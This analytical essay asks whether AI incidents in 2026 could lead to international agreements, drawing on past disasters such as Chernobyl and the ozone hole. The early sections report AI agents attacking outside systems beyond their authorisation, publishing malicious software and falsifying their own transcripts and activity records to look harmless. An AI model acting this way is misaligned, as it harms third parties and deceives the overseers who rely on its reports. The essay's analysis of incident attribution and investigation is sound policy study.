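Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He says a company that doesn't specify what its software may do should not be surprised when the software tries every route to its goal. Desai thinks the word "rogue" excuses companies by suggesting they could have done little. Heidy Khlaaf objected to the word in July for similar reasons. Common Dreams also quotes her as saying that very few people understand the limitations of sandboxes, the sealed environments where companies test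 models.

Anthropic's cases seemed to fit this view. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a mistake in the set-up, and did not limit where they could search. In July the company judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. (A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.)

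In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had re-examined the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran. During the test the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The researchers edited what the model could see at several points in the record and restarted it from there. When they made the signs that it was on the real internet clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

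Researchers also showed other copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

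A developer with full access to its own model changed its explanation of the incident within six weeks. A foreign official who had read only the July report would have had good reason to attribute the incident to faulty wiring.

Other cases fit Desai's view less well. OpenAI's agents got round the limits it had set. Some wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, then went ahead. Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so a mistaken connection cannot explain that case. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's report that an agent used fake identities to persuade a real person to approve harmful code, then edited its earlier activity to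 look harmless when somebody challenged it in public.

Techdirt dislikes the word "rogue" as much as Desai does but still finds the incidents worrying. That seems right, because someone can blame a company and also fear the technology. OpenAI thinks its own training may have encouraged the agents to cheat by rewarding them when they did. This was a human failing, but other developers train models in similar ways.

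The important question for a treaty is whether a careful developer can remove the behaviour and whether it stays away as models improve. Anthropic's evidence is mixed. In a re-creation of the kind of test that went wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still a high rate. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result does not show how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

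A government that wants to keep its laboratories moving will prefer to blame the set-up, since a company can fix that without any treaty.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November, failures hit American airlines, banks and technology companies within days of one another, and many people feared a cyberattack. Officials told the House Homeland Security Committee that the causes were routine maintenance and software patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98 percent" certain there had been no attack.

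Another explanation gave AI an indirect part. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed sources described what bank executives and the National Security Agency had told members of Congress. By this account, AI models had found serious flaws in the organisations' software. The organisations knew that attackers had similar tools, so they hurried to install many fixes at once, which overwhelmed their systems. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

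On this account, no AI system malfunctioned and the repairs were sensible, but without AI there would have been far fewer repairs to rush. News outlets covered the same report under headlines that gave different causes for the outages. Stanciuc's headline gave hurried fixes as the cause, while the headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, gave AI.

The push to fix vulnerabilities does not obviously explain every outage, either. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the causes that officials and companies gave. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded all flights on 13 November after work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an old system with data. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University,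 complained that "no one has fully explained anything".

The growth in repairs shows that operators were under strain. To blame AI for a particular outage, somebody would have to trace the failed update to a flaw, and the flaw to the model that found it. Officials had not publicly done this for any outage by 24 November.

Even if AI was behind most of the outages, it is unclear what they are a warning of. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, treats them as a preview, because AI will keep finding flaws in ageing systems. The obvious remedies are newer computers and better-tested repairs. Arun Sundararajan, also at New York University, told ABC News that finding flaws had improved dramatically but fixing them had not sped up to match. A government that agreed might well want to use more AI to write and test the repairs.

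### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

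The dispute is about AI's share of the blame. If the intelligence was out of date, officers working without AI might have chosen the same building. But AI could still be the reason the building was hit, if it increased the number of strikes. Suppose one strike in 500 hits the wrong building, whether or not AI helps choose it. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will make this mistake about every five days. One that strikes 1,000 will make it twice a day, and so kill far more people by mistake, even though its individual decisions are no worse.

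Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The armed forces have the records of the strike, whereas the developers had the records of the agent incidents.

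Good evidence would show which system proposed the target, how old the information was and how long anyone spent checking it. It would also compare the error rate for targets proposed by AI with the rate for targets people chose without it. Publishing this would reveal how the United States selects targets, so the Pentagon has a reason to keep it secret even if the software did not cause the error. Iran and its friends have little reason to give the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt.

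### A rise in attacks with no single event

The fourth case is a series of attacks with no single date. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre said the methods were not new but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

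Criminals and spies had used AI before that. CircleID covered the largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over the following months. More such cases followed in the autumn, so it is hard to say when a warning began.

Figures from Japan show the difficulty of establishing what part AI played. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

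Epidemiologists would compare October's 52 breaches a day with the rate expected without AI. If that rate is 7 a day, then (52 − 7)/52, or about 87%, of October's breaches would not have happened without AI. If AI explains only half of the increase, the share is about 43%. Neither calculation shows which breaches AI caused. The count may also be misleading, since one break-in at a supplier can produce reports from many of its customers.

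People can accept statistical evidence of this kind, but they tend to do so slowly. Strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950, but the US Surgeon General did not endorse the conclusion until 1964. However, accepting a trend does not require blaming any particular government, and officials in several countries can look for it in their own figures.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

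Governments can also disagree for years about basic facts. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1980, the United States publicly raised its suspicion that the anthrax had leaked from a military laboratory that was making biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had renounced in a 1972 treaty.

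The Soviet government kept giving the same explanation and in 1988 sent doctors to the United States to present it. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin finally said that the military had been responsible.

The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes. In 1993, they and their colleagues used these to show that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

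Meselson visited Sverdlovsk with a team and asked families where the victims had been in early April. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped the answers. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Animals had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Tainted meat would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

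Moscow had a strong reason to lie, because the truth would have exposed a breach of the treaty. A treaty limiting AI would create a similar problem, because a government that lost control of a secret, banned project could explain the accident only by admitting to the project. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic could disclose embarrassing accidents in 2026 without admitting to a banned activity.

Evidence of an AI accident could also be easier to destroy. An accident inside a closed network leaves no tissue samples or dead sheep, and the people who run the network can delete its records. If the AI system breaks into computers abroad, however, it may leave traces on machines its owner cannot reach.

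### What a rival government would believe

Suppose an American AI system shuts down a Chinese port, and Washington says it was an accident. Before the statement, Beijing thought an accident and an attack were equally likely. Washington would certainly say it was an accident if it was one, but there is perhaps a 90% chance that it would say the same after an attack. The statement should therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to about 53%, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45).

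Suppose that experts whom Beijing trusts can examine the records, and that they would confirm a real accident 90% of the time and mistake an attack for an accident 10% of the time. If they conclude that it was an accident, Beijing's estimate of the chance that it was one should rise from 50% to 90%. The figures are invented, but they show why a denial alone is such weak evidence.

Embarrassing admissions are more believable than denials, and OpenAI gained little obvious benefit from saying that its models had hacked another company. But a fund manager quoted by Common Dreams in July noted that the admission came days after the release of a strong new Chinese model, and interpreted it as an argument for a national AI strategy. A suspicious government could go further and call such an admission advertising or lobbying.

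Records from the victim, Hugging Face, are better evidence. The company had begun to reconstruct the attack before OpenAI contacted it, and in late July it published a report with evidence from its own systems. When two organisations with different interests hold matching records, neither can easily have invented its account.

Developers could also make changes to their records easier to detect. Each day, a company could compute a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and deposit it with an outside body. If anyone later altered the logs, they would no longer match the hash. The outside body would not need to see the logs until something went wrong. But the hash would not help detect entries falsified before the deposit. Since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts, a company would have to run its logging on a system that its agents could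 not reach.

After an AI accident, investigators can run the model again, an advantage they lack in most other accidents. Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5 partly because it reran the model, and it released the transcript so that others could study it. A rival's scientists could learn even more from the model itself, but handing it over would also give them a capable hacking tool. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the July attack.

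In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf argues that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite the makers' concern for their intellectual property, they can get access to AI too. This argument is persuasive for a company and its own regulator, but less so for two governments that fear each other's weapons.

Stronger domestic investigators would solve part of the problem. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents and open the most serious to independent investigation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes experts' calls for a federal agency to investigate AI companies. Such an agency could stop companies from choosing what outsiders see and when. But the Chinese government might trust the agency no more than it trusts OpenAI, so the most serious events may require a joint investigation.

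How quickly a rival government could become confident about AI's part would depend heavily on the kind of event. The times below are rough guesses.

| Event | Who holds the main evidence | When a rival might be confident of AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find dangerous behaviour in a model that anyone can download | Anyone who repeats the test | Days |
| A company's agent breaks into an organisation abroad | The developer and the victim | Weeks, if the victim notices |
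| Hackers use a model that runs on a company's computers | The company | Weeks or months, if the rival trusts the company |
| Hackers use a downloaded model | The hackers | Perhaps never |
| Hurried repairs of AI-found flaws cause outages | Many separate operators | Perhaps never |
| A strike that AI helped to plan hits the wrong target | The armed forces | Years |
| A secret government project loses control of a model inside its own network | That government | Perhaps only after a change of regime |

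The events that are easiest to attribute have done little harm so far, and Minab, the deadliest of the 2026 cases, is one of the hardest to attribute. But an event could be both frightening and easy to attribute. If an AI agent escaped from a company and disabled hospitals in the United States and China in the same week, each government would have its own victims and records, and neither would have to rely on the other's account to know that something had gone wrong.

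## When past disasters led to international agreements and when they did not

People who expect an AI disaster to lead to a treaty often point to Chernobyl. After a reactor at the Soviet nuclear power station exploded in April 1986, governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed on two binding conventions within five months. Fallout had given other countries their own evidence of the accident, so they didn't have to rely on Moscow's account. But other frightening events, some far deadlier, led to slower agreements, weaker ones or none.

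### Chernobyl, from the alarm to the treaties

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl during a test for which operators had disabled the automatic shutdown system. Radioactive material escaped for about ten days. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours.

On the morning of 28 April, workers arriving at Forsmark, a nuclear power station north of Stockholm, set off radiation alarms. Managers could not identify the source and sent about 800 people away, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. Sweden's radiation protection institute (SSI) received reports of raised radiation at around 10 am and convened a task force half an hour later, according to SSI's *Chernobyl* (1986). Radiation readings were also high in Finland and Norway, and the wind had been blowing from the east.

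When Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked what had happened, Soviet authorities said they knew of no problem, according to a news report from the time, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. Time magazine reported that the denials went on for six hours. At 9 pm, about 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement admitting an accident.

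Whether the wind carried fallout to other countries mattered a great deal. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals, but the accident led to no treaty. The fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

On 5 May 1986 the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies publicly criticised the Soviet government for withholding information about the Chernobyl accident. In a televised speech on 14 May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accused Western powers of exploiting the accident but also offered to support better international rules on notification and assistance. A week later the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both superpowers belonged, decided to convene experts to draft two agreements, according to the IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in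 nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986). The experts started work in July, and on 26 September the agency's members adopted one convention on early notification of accidents and another on assistance after them.

Stephen Burns, then a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives three reasons for this speed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018). Negotiators left safety standards for later because a debate about them could easily have become a debate about Soviet reactor designs. They had recent guidelines to work from. They also chose wording so flexible that governments could mostly decide for themselves how to comply.

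Of these cases, Chernobyl offers the best evidence that a shock can change what governments will accept, because advisory guidelines already existed before the accident. In the mid-1960s, the IAEA's members had given up on a draft agreement on emergency assistance. The United States and others tried again after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but a binding agreement seemed likely to take too long, according to the NEA and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Experts wrote the advisory guidelines instead, and the IAEA issued them in 1984 and 1985. After Chernobyl, governments used the same institution and much of the same material to produce treaties in four months. Since they already had a text and a forum, the disaster probably made them willing to be bound.

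### How little governments had to promise

But the conventions required very little. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a government has to report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government largely judges for itself whether an accident meets these conditions. The lawyer Carlton Stoiber complained of "weasel words", and Burns wonders whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl even if the convention had been in force.

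Governments "may" report other nuclear accidents, including those involving weapons, but don't have to. India objected to this gap when it signed. The five recognised nuclear powers later said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. A government can also opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins, and can leave the agreement on a year's notice.

The convention on assistance is just as mild. A government that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can provide any, and it may refuse. Neither convention set safety standards or gave inspectors access to reactors.

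Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of power reactors, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its members report on their own plants and review one another's reports, but a poor review carries no penalty. Some lawyers called this arrangement toothless, though later assessments were more favorable.

Chernobyl led governments to agree on contact channels, the weakest kind of agreement, within five months and on shared standards within eight years. It never led to verified limits, the strongest kind. Wide membership was easier to achieve, and the NEA's page on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

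### Two nuclear accidents without a new treaty

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania while an instrument wrongly showed it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam, and part of the reactor core melted. The extra radiation at the edge of the site was about one millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. About 140,000 people left the area anyway, according to The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics that has compared several past disasters as possible precedents for AI.

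Valves of this kind had already stuck at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, where the operators noticed in time. American regulators knew about the Ohio case, but nobody had passed the warning to Three Mile Island. Governments could deal with that failure to share information without a treaty. The OECD countries approved a system for reporting incidents in 1981, and the IAEA extended it to its members two years later. The agency also began sending experts to review the safety of plants whose governments invited them.

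After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but it produced much of what governments and companies used to respond to Chernobyl seven years later, so counting treaties alone would understate its effect.

Fukushima is harder to explain. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the plant's cooling systems, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and more than 160,000 people fled. Japan contacted the IAEA within about an hour and a half of the earthquake, in line with the 1986 convention, although an open government with good foreign relations might have done so without the convention. In September all 151 members of the agency endorsed a nonbinding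 action plan.

Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to force operators to spend more on safety. The Japan Times (2015) reported that opponents argued the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, and that diplomats blamed the United States for derailing it. Swissinfo reported that diplomats also said Russia had joined the United States in resisting it, even though the crisis in Ukraine had brought relations between the two countries to their lowest point since the Cold War. In February 2015 the members concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted a declaration of principles instead (IAEA, 2015).

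The United States and Russia were on the same side, so rivalry between them can't explain this result. The United States generated the most nuclear power of any country and Russia exported the most reactors, so both had reasons to dislike a costly new rule. Governments whose companies lead in AI could similarly share an interest in weak rules.

Burns does not consider the lack of a new treaty after Fukushima a failure, because better technical standards and emergency plans were more useful than new treaty text. This view is reasonable for reactors, since a country that runs one safely protects its own people first. It is less reassuring for AI, which each government may hope to develop faster while others hold back.

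### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting high into the atmosphere and releasing chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for years. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer with no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, in which industrialised countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

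When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so the hole was a less clear warning than it now appears. Some thought unusual air currents might explain it, and the aircraft expedition that made the decisive measurements was still under way. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, presents the protocol in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) as a decision to act before the science was certain. Negotiators could not use the hole as proof, but it helped to make people worry about the ozone layer.

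Agreement had also become easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, accepted the case for international limits in 1986. It still expected to need about five years to bring substitutes to market, but it saw a potential business in selling them. The Option Space credits these substitutes for DuPont's decision, though it describes them as already developed and profitable. Nobody has a comparable substitute to offer a government that gives up more capable AI.

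The protocol itself changed governments' incentives. Members restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries that refuse to join lose customers. Members can also tighten existing limits by a vote that binds all of them, without sending the change to every parliament. In 1990 they used this power to turn the promised cut into a complete phase-out, and they agreed on a fund to help poorer countries comply. The world has since eliminated about 98% of its use of ozone-depleting substances.

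### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came close to nuclear war. Communication was dangerously slow. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

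The United States had already proposed a direct link in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. Those talks had stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. Inspections seemed necessary because an underground test could look like an earthquake. In 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. Each side could detect all other tests from a distance, so inspections were no longer an obstacle, and the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. Both countries then carried out hundreds of tests underground.

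The crisis probably also encouraged arms racing. Khrushchev had backed down from a weaker position, and the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The number of Soviet nuclear warheads roughly quadrupled over the next ten years. Part of that expansion would have happened anyway, but governments can respond to the same scare with a hotline, a treaty and a bigger arsenal.

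The two leaders were frightened at the same moment by the same thing, and each knew the other was frightened. For a warning about AI, this is the most encouraging feature, but an accident in one country's laboratory would not easily have the same effect.

### COVID-19 and its disputed origin

COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these accidents. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic led to about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. Governments had already strengthened the International Health Regulations after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The regulations require them to report a potential international health emergency to the WHO within 24 hours of identifying it.

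The United States and China soon quarreled over where the virus came from. President Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought it to Wuhan. In June 2025, a group of experts advising the WHO still could not determine the virus's origin, partly because China had not supplied data they had asked for.

Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it and 11 abstained. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. The text gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Governments left the hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for a later annex. The agreement could not open for signature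 until they had settled that question.

The Option Space describes the disputed origin as a notable barrier to the kind of rapid cooperation that followed Chernobyl. The dispute damaged relations, but governments could write this agreement without settling it, because better preparation is useful whether a virus comes from a market or a laboratory. They would have needed to settle it to agree on strict new laboratory controls, and the agreement covers laboratory safety only in general terms.

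Governments that still disagree about whether an incident was an accident or an attack could likewise agree on an AI hotline, but probably not on limits to training.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

In 1944 and 1945, before anyone had used an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr warned of "a disastrous competition" unless governments established international control, according to the IAEA's *Decisive Years*. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people by the end of the year. After that, nobody doubted the danger or what had caused the destruction. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons.

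Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the commission, presented a plan that June under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would dispose of its bombs after these controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. They would keep the veto.

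Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and give up making a bomb while the United States still had several. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have to destroy its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

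A better sequence of steps might not have saved the negotiations. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway describes how Stalin set up a special committee to run a crash programme only two weeks after Hiroshima. The bombing had shown both how terrible the weapon was and how vulnerable a country without one would be. Twelve years later, Sputnik made Americans feel vulnerable in a similar way, though less strongly. Hiroshima is a good comparison for some demonstrations of AI, but not for a reactor accident, mainly because the bomb was useful to the country that had it.

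### Testing five conditions

The Option Space concludes from its own set of cases that warning shots are more likely to lead to international agreements when five conditions are already in place: a capable institution, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, politics that favour cooperation and an available solution. It does not examine the Baruch Plan and mentions the Cuban crisis only in passing. The table applies the conditions to all seven cases, and several entries are matters of judgement.

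| Event | Institution in place | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Politics aligned | Solution available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Only a new UN commission | Yes | Not shared by the rivals | No | Two rival plans | No agreement |
| Cuba, 1962 | Weak | Yes | Threatened only | Yes, on narrow steps | Yes | Hotline and partial test ban |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Not for a treaty | Partly | Guidelines |
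| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not at signing | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Binding limits |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on narrow steps | Yes | Two modest conventions |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Yes | Action plan and declaration |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Agreement without the United States |

Chernobyl meets all five conditions, but the conditions were partly based on it. The IAEA was also available after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, so having an institution was not enough by itself to produce an agreement.

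Treaties were less common when the cause of a disaster was clear. Only two of the five cases with a clear cause led to a treaty, while both cases with an unclear or disputed cause did. This is probably because those two, the ozone hole and COVID-19, affected so many countries that governments had reason to act despite their doubts.

Harm across borders matches the outcomes more closely. All three cases with substantial cross-border harm led to a binding text, compared with one of the other four. But even if such harm made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the four that did is 4 in 35, or about 11%. If each of the five conditions had the same chance of matching the outcomes this well by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is about 45% (1 − (31/35)⁵).

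Aligned politics matches the results most closely, but this may be partly circular, because it is easy to infer that politics favoured cooperation from the fact that governments cooperated. To use the condition as a forecast, people would have to judge the politics before knowing the result. Many would probably have judged the politics unfavourable in early May 1986, when the G7 was criticising Moscow and Gorbachev was about to accuse the West of exploiting the Chernobyl accident.

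The Cuban missile crisis fits the five conditions worst. There was no nuclear explosion, and the two leaders dealt with each other largely outside any institution. The conditions were meant for accidents and other public harms, and a near miss between two armed rivals may work differently. The ozone hole also fits awkwardly, because it was the visible part of a slow process that scientists had predicted eleven years earlier.

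Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Even if each condition is only present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, so most have no example. The Option Space uses cases chosen partly because people often mention them in debates about AI, and it describes the result as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

Famous disasters also tend to be those that led to change. A gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, but the International Labour Organization did not adopt a convention on major industrial accidents until 1993. A fair sample would include Bhopal, Mayak and many accidents that hardly anyone remembers, and would probably show a smaller share of disasters leading to agreements.

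Even a few cases can disprove sweeping claims. The Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl show that frightened rivals can reach agreements within months. The ozone talks show that countries can agree before the cause is proven, and the failure of the Baruch Plan shows that undeniable danger may not be enough to produce an agreement. But we can't use these cases to estimate how likely an AI disaster is to lead to a treaty.

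After both the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, governments took up existing proposals and removed the parts they were most likely to fight over, which suggests that agreements of this kind can come quickly. Governments have less to build on for AI, because there is no equivalent of the IAEA, which in 1986 had technical experts, treaty lawyers, and both the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

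### How far AI would advance during the negotiations

Taking as long to reach an agreement would matter more for AI than it did for reactors, which changed little between 1979 and 1986. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks mostly involve software.

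Dividing the months an agreement took by 3.6 gives the number of doublings that would fit in that time. The last column uses the slower rate that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months.

| Agreement | Counted from | Months to adoption or signature | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions | Explosion | 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
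| US–Soviet hotline | End of the Cuban crisis | 8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Partial test ban | End of the Cuban crisis | 9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Montreal Protocol | Report of the ozone hole | 28 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate | 41 | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl explosion | 98 | 27.2 | 14.0 |

In five months, the time horizon would double 1.4 times, growing about 2.6-fold. The best public models, which can now manage tasks of up to about 27 hours, would reach about 70 hours. Over 41 months, the horizon would grow about 2,700-fold, to tasks that would take a person roughly 36 working years. That last figure is unreliable because it assumes that a recent trend will continue for more than three years. Even so, if a treaty took as long as the Pandemic Agreement, the AI systems in use when it came into force could easily be very different from those that frightened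 governments into negotiating.

The recent doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and it changed by less than 10% in every variation. Within that range, the Pandemic Agreement's 41 months cover about 10 to 13 doublings.

The meaning of a doubling is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings therefore measure the pace of change on one scale but don't show how quickly AI becomes more dangerous.

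The times in the table also depend on the start date. The IAEA set up the expert group behind the Chernobyl guidelines in February 1982, so the whole process took about 55 months, or 15 doublings. The Pandemic Agreement took 64 months, or nearly 18 doublings, counted from January 2020, when the WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19. The five months after Chernobyl show roughly how fast governments can finish an agreement, so they are a poor guide to how fast governments can start one from nothing.

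Rapid progress would weaken some agreements more than others. A duty to report accidents would still make sense after several doublings, but a fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model might not, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Governments could tighten limits by vote, as members of the Montreal Protocol do, which avoids a new round of ratification. But such changes normally take effect six months after formal notice, or about 1.7 doublings at the current rate.

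## What governments agreed during and after the AI incidents of 2026

The United States and China had already agreed to hold talks on AI when OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Some of what followed the year's incidents might therefore have happened without them, which makes 2026 an imperfect first test of whether incidents lead to agreements.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

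In April Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because it was so good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

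Mythos was a demonstration of capability. Sceptics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating what their models can do to attract customers. With Mythos, Anthropic turned customers away, which made its alarm more believable, although scarcity can also be good advertising. The restriction didn't last long. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

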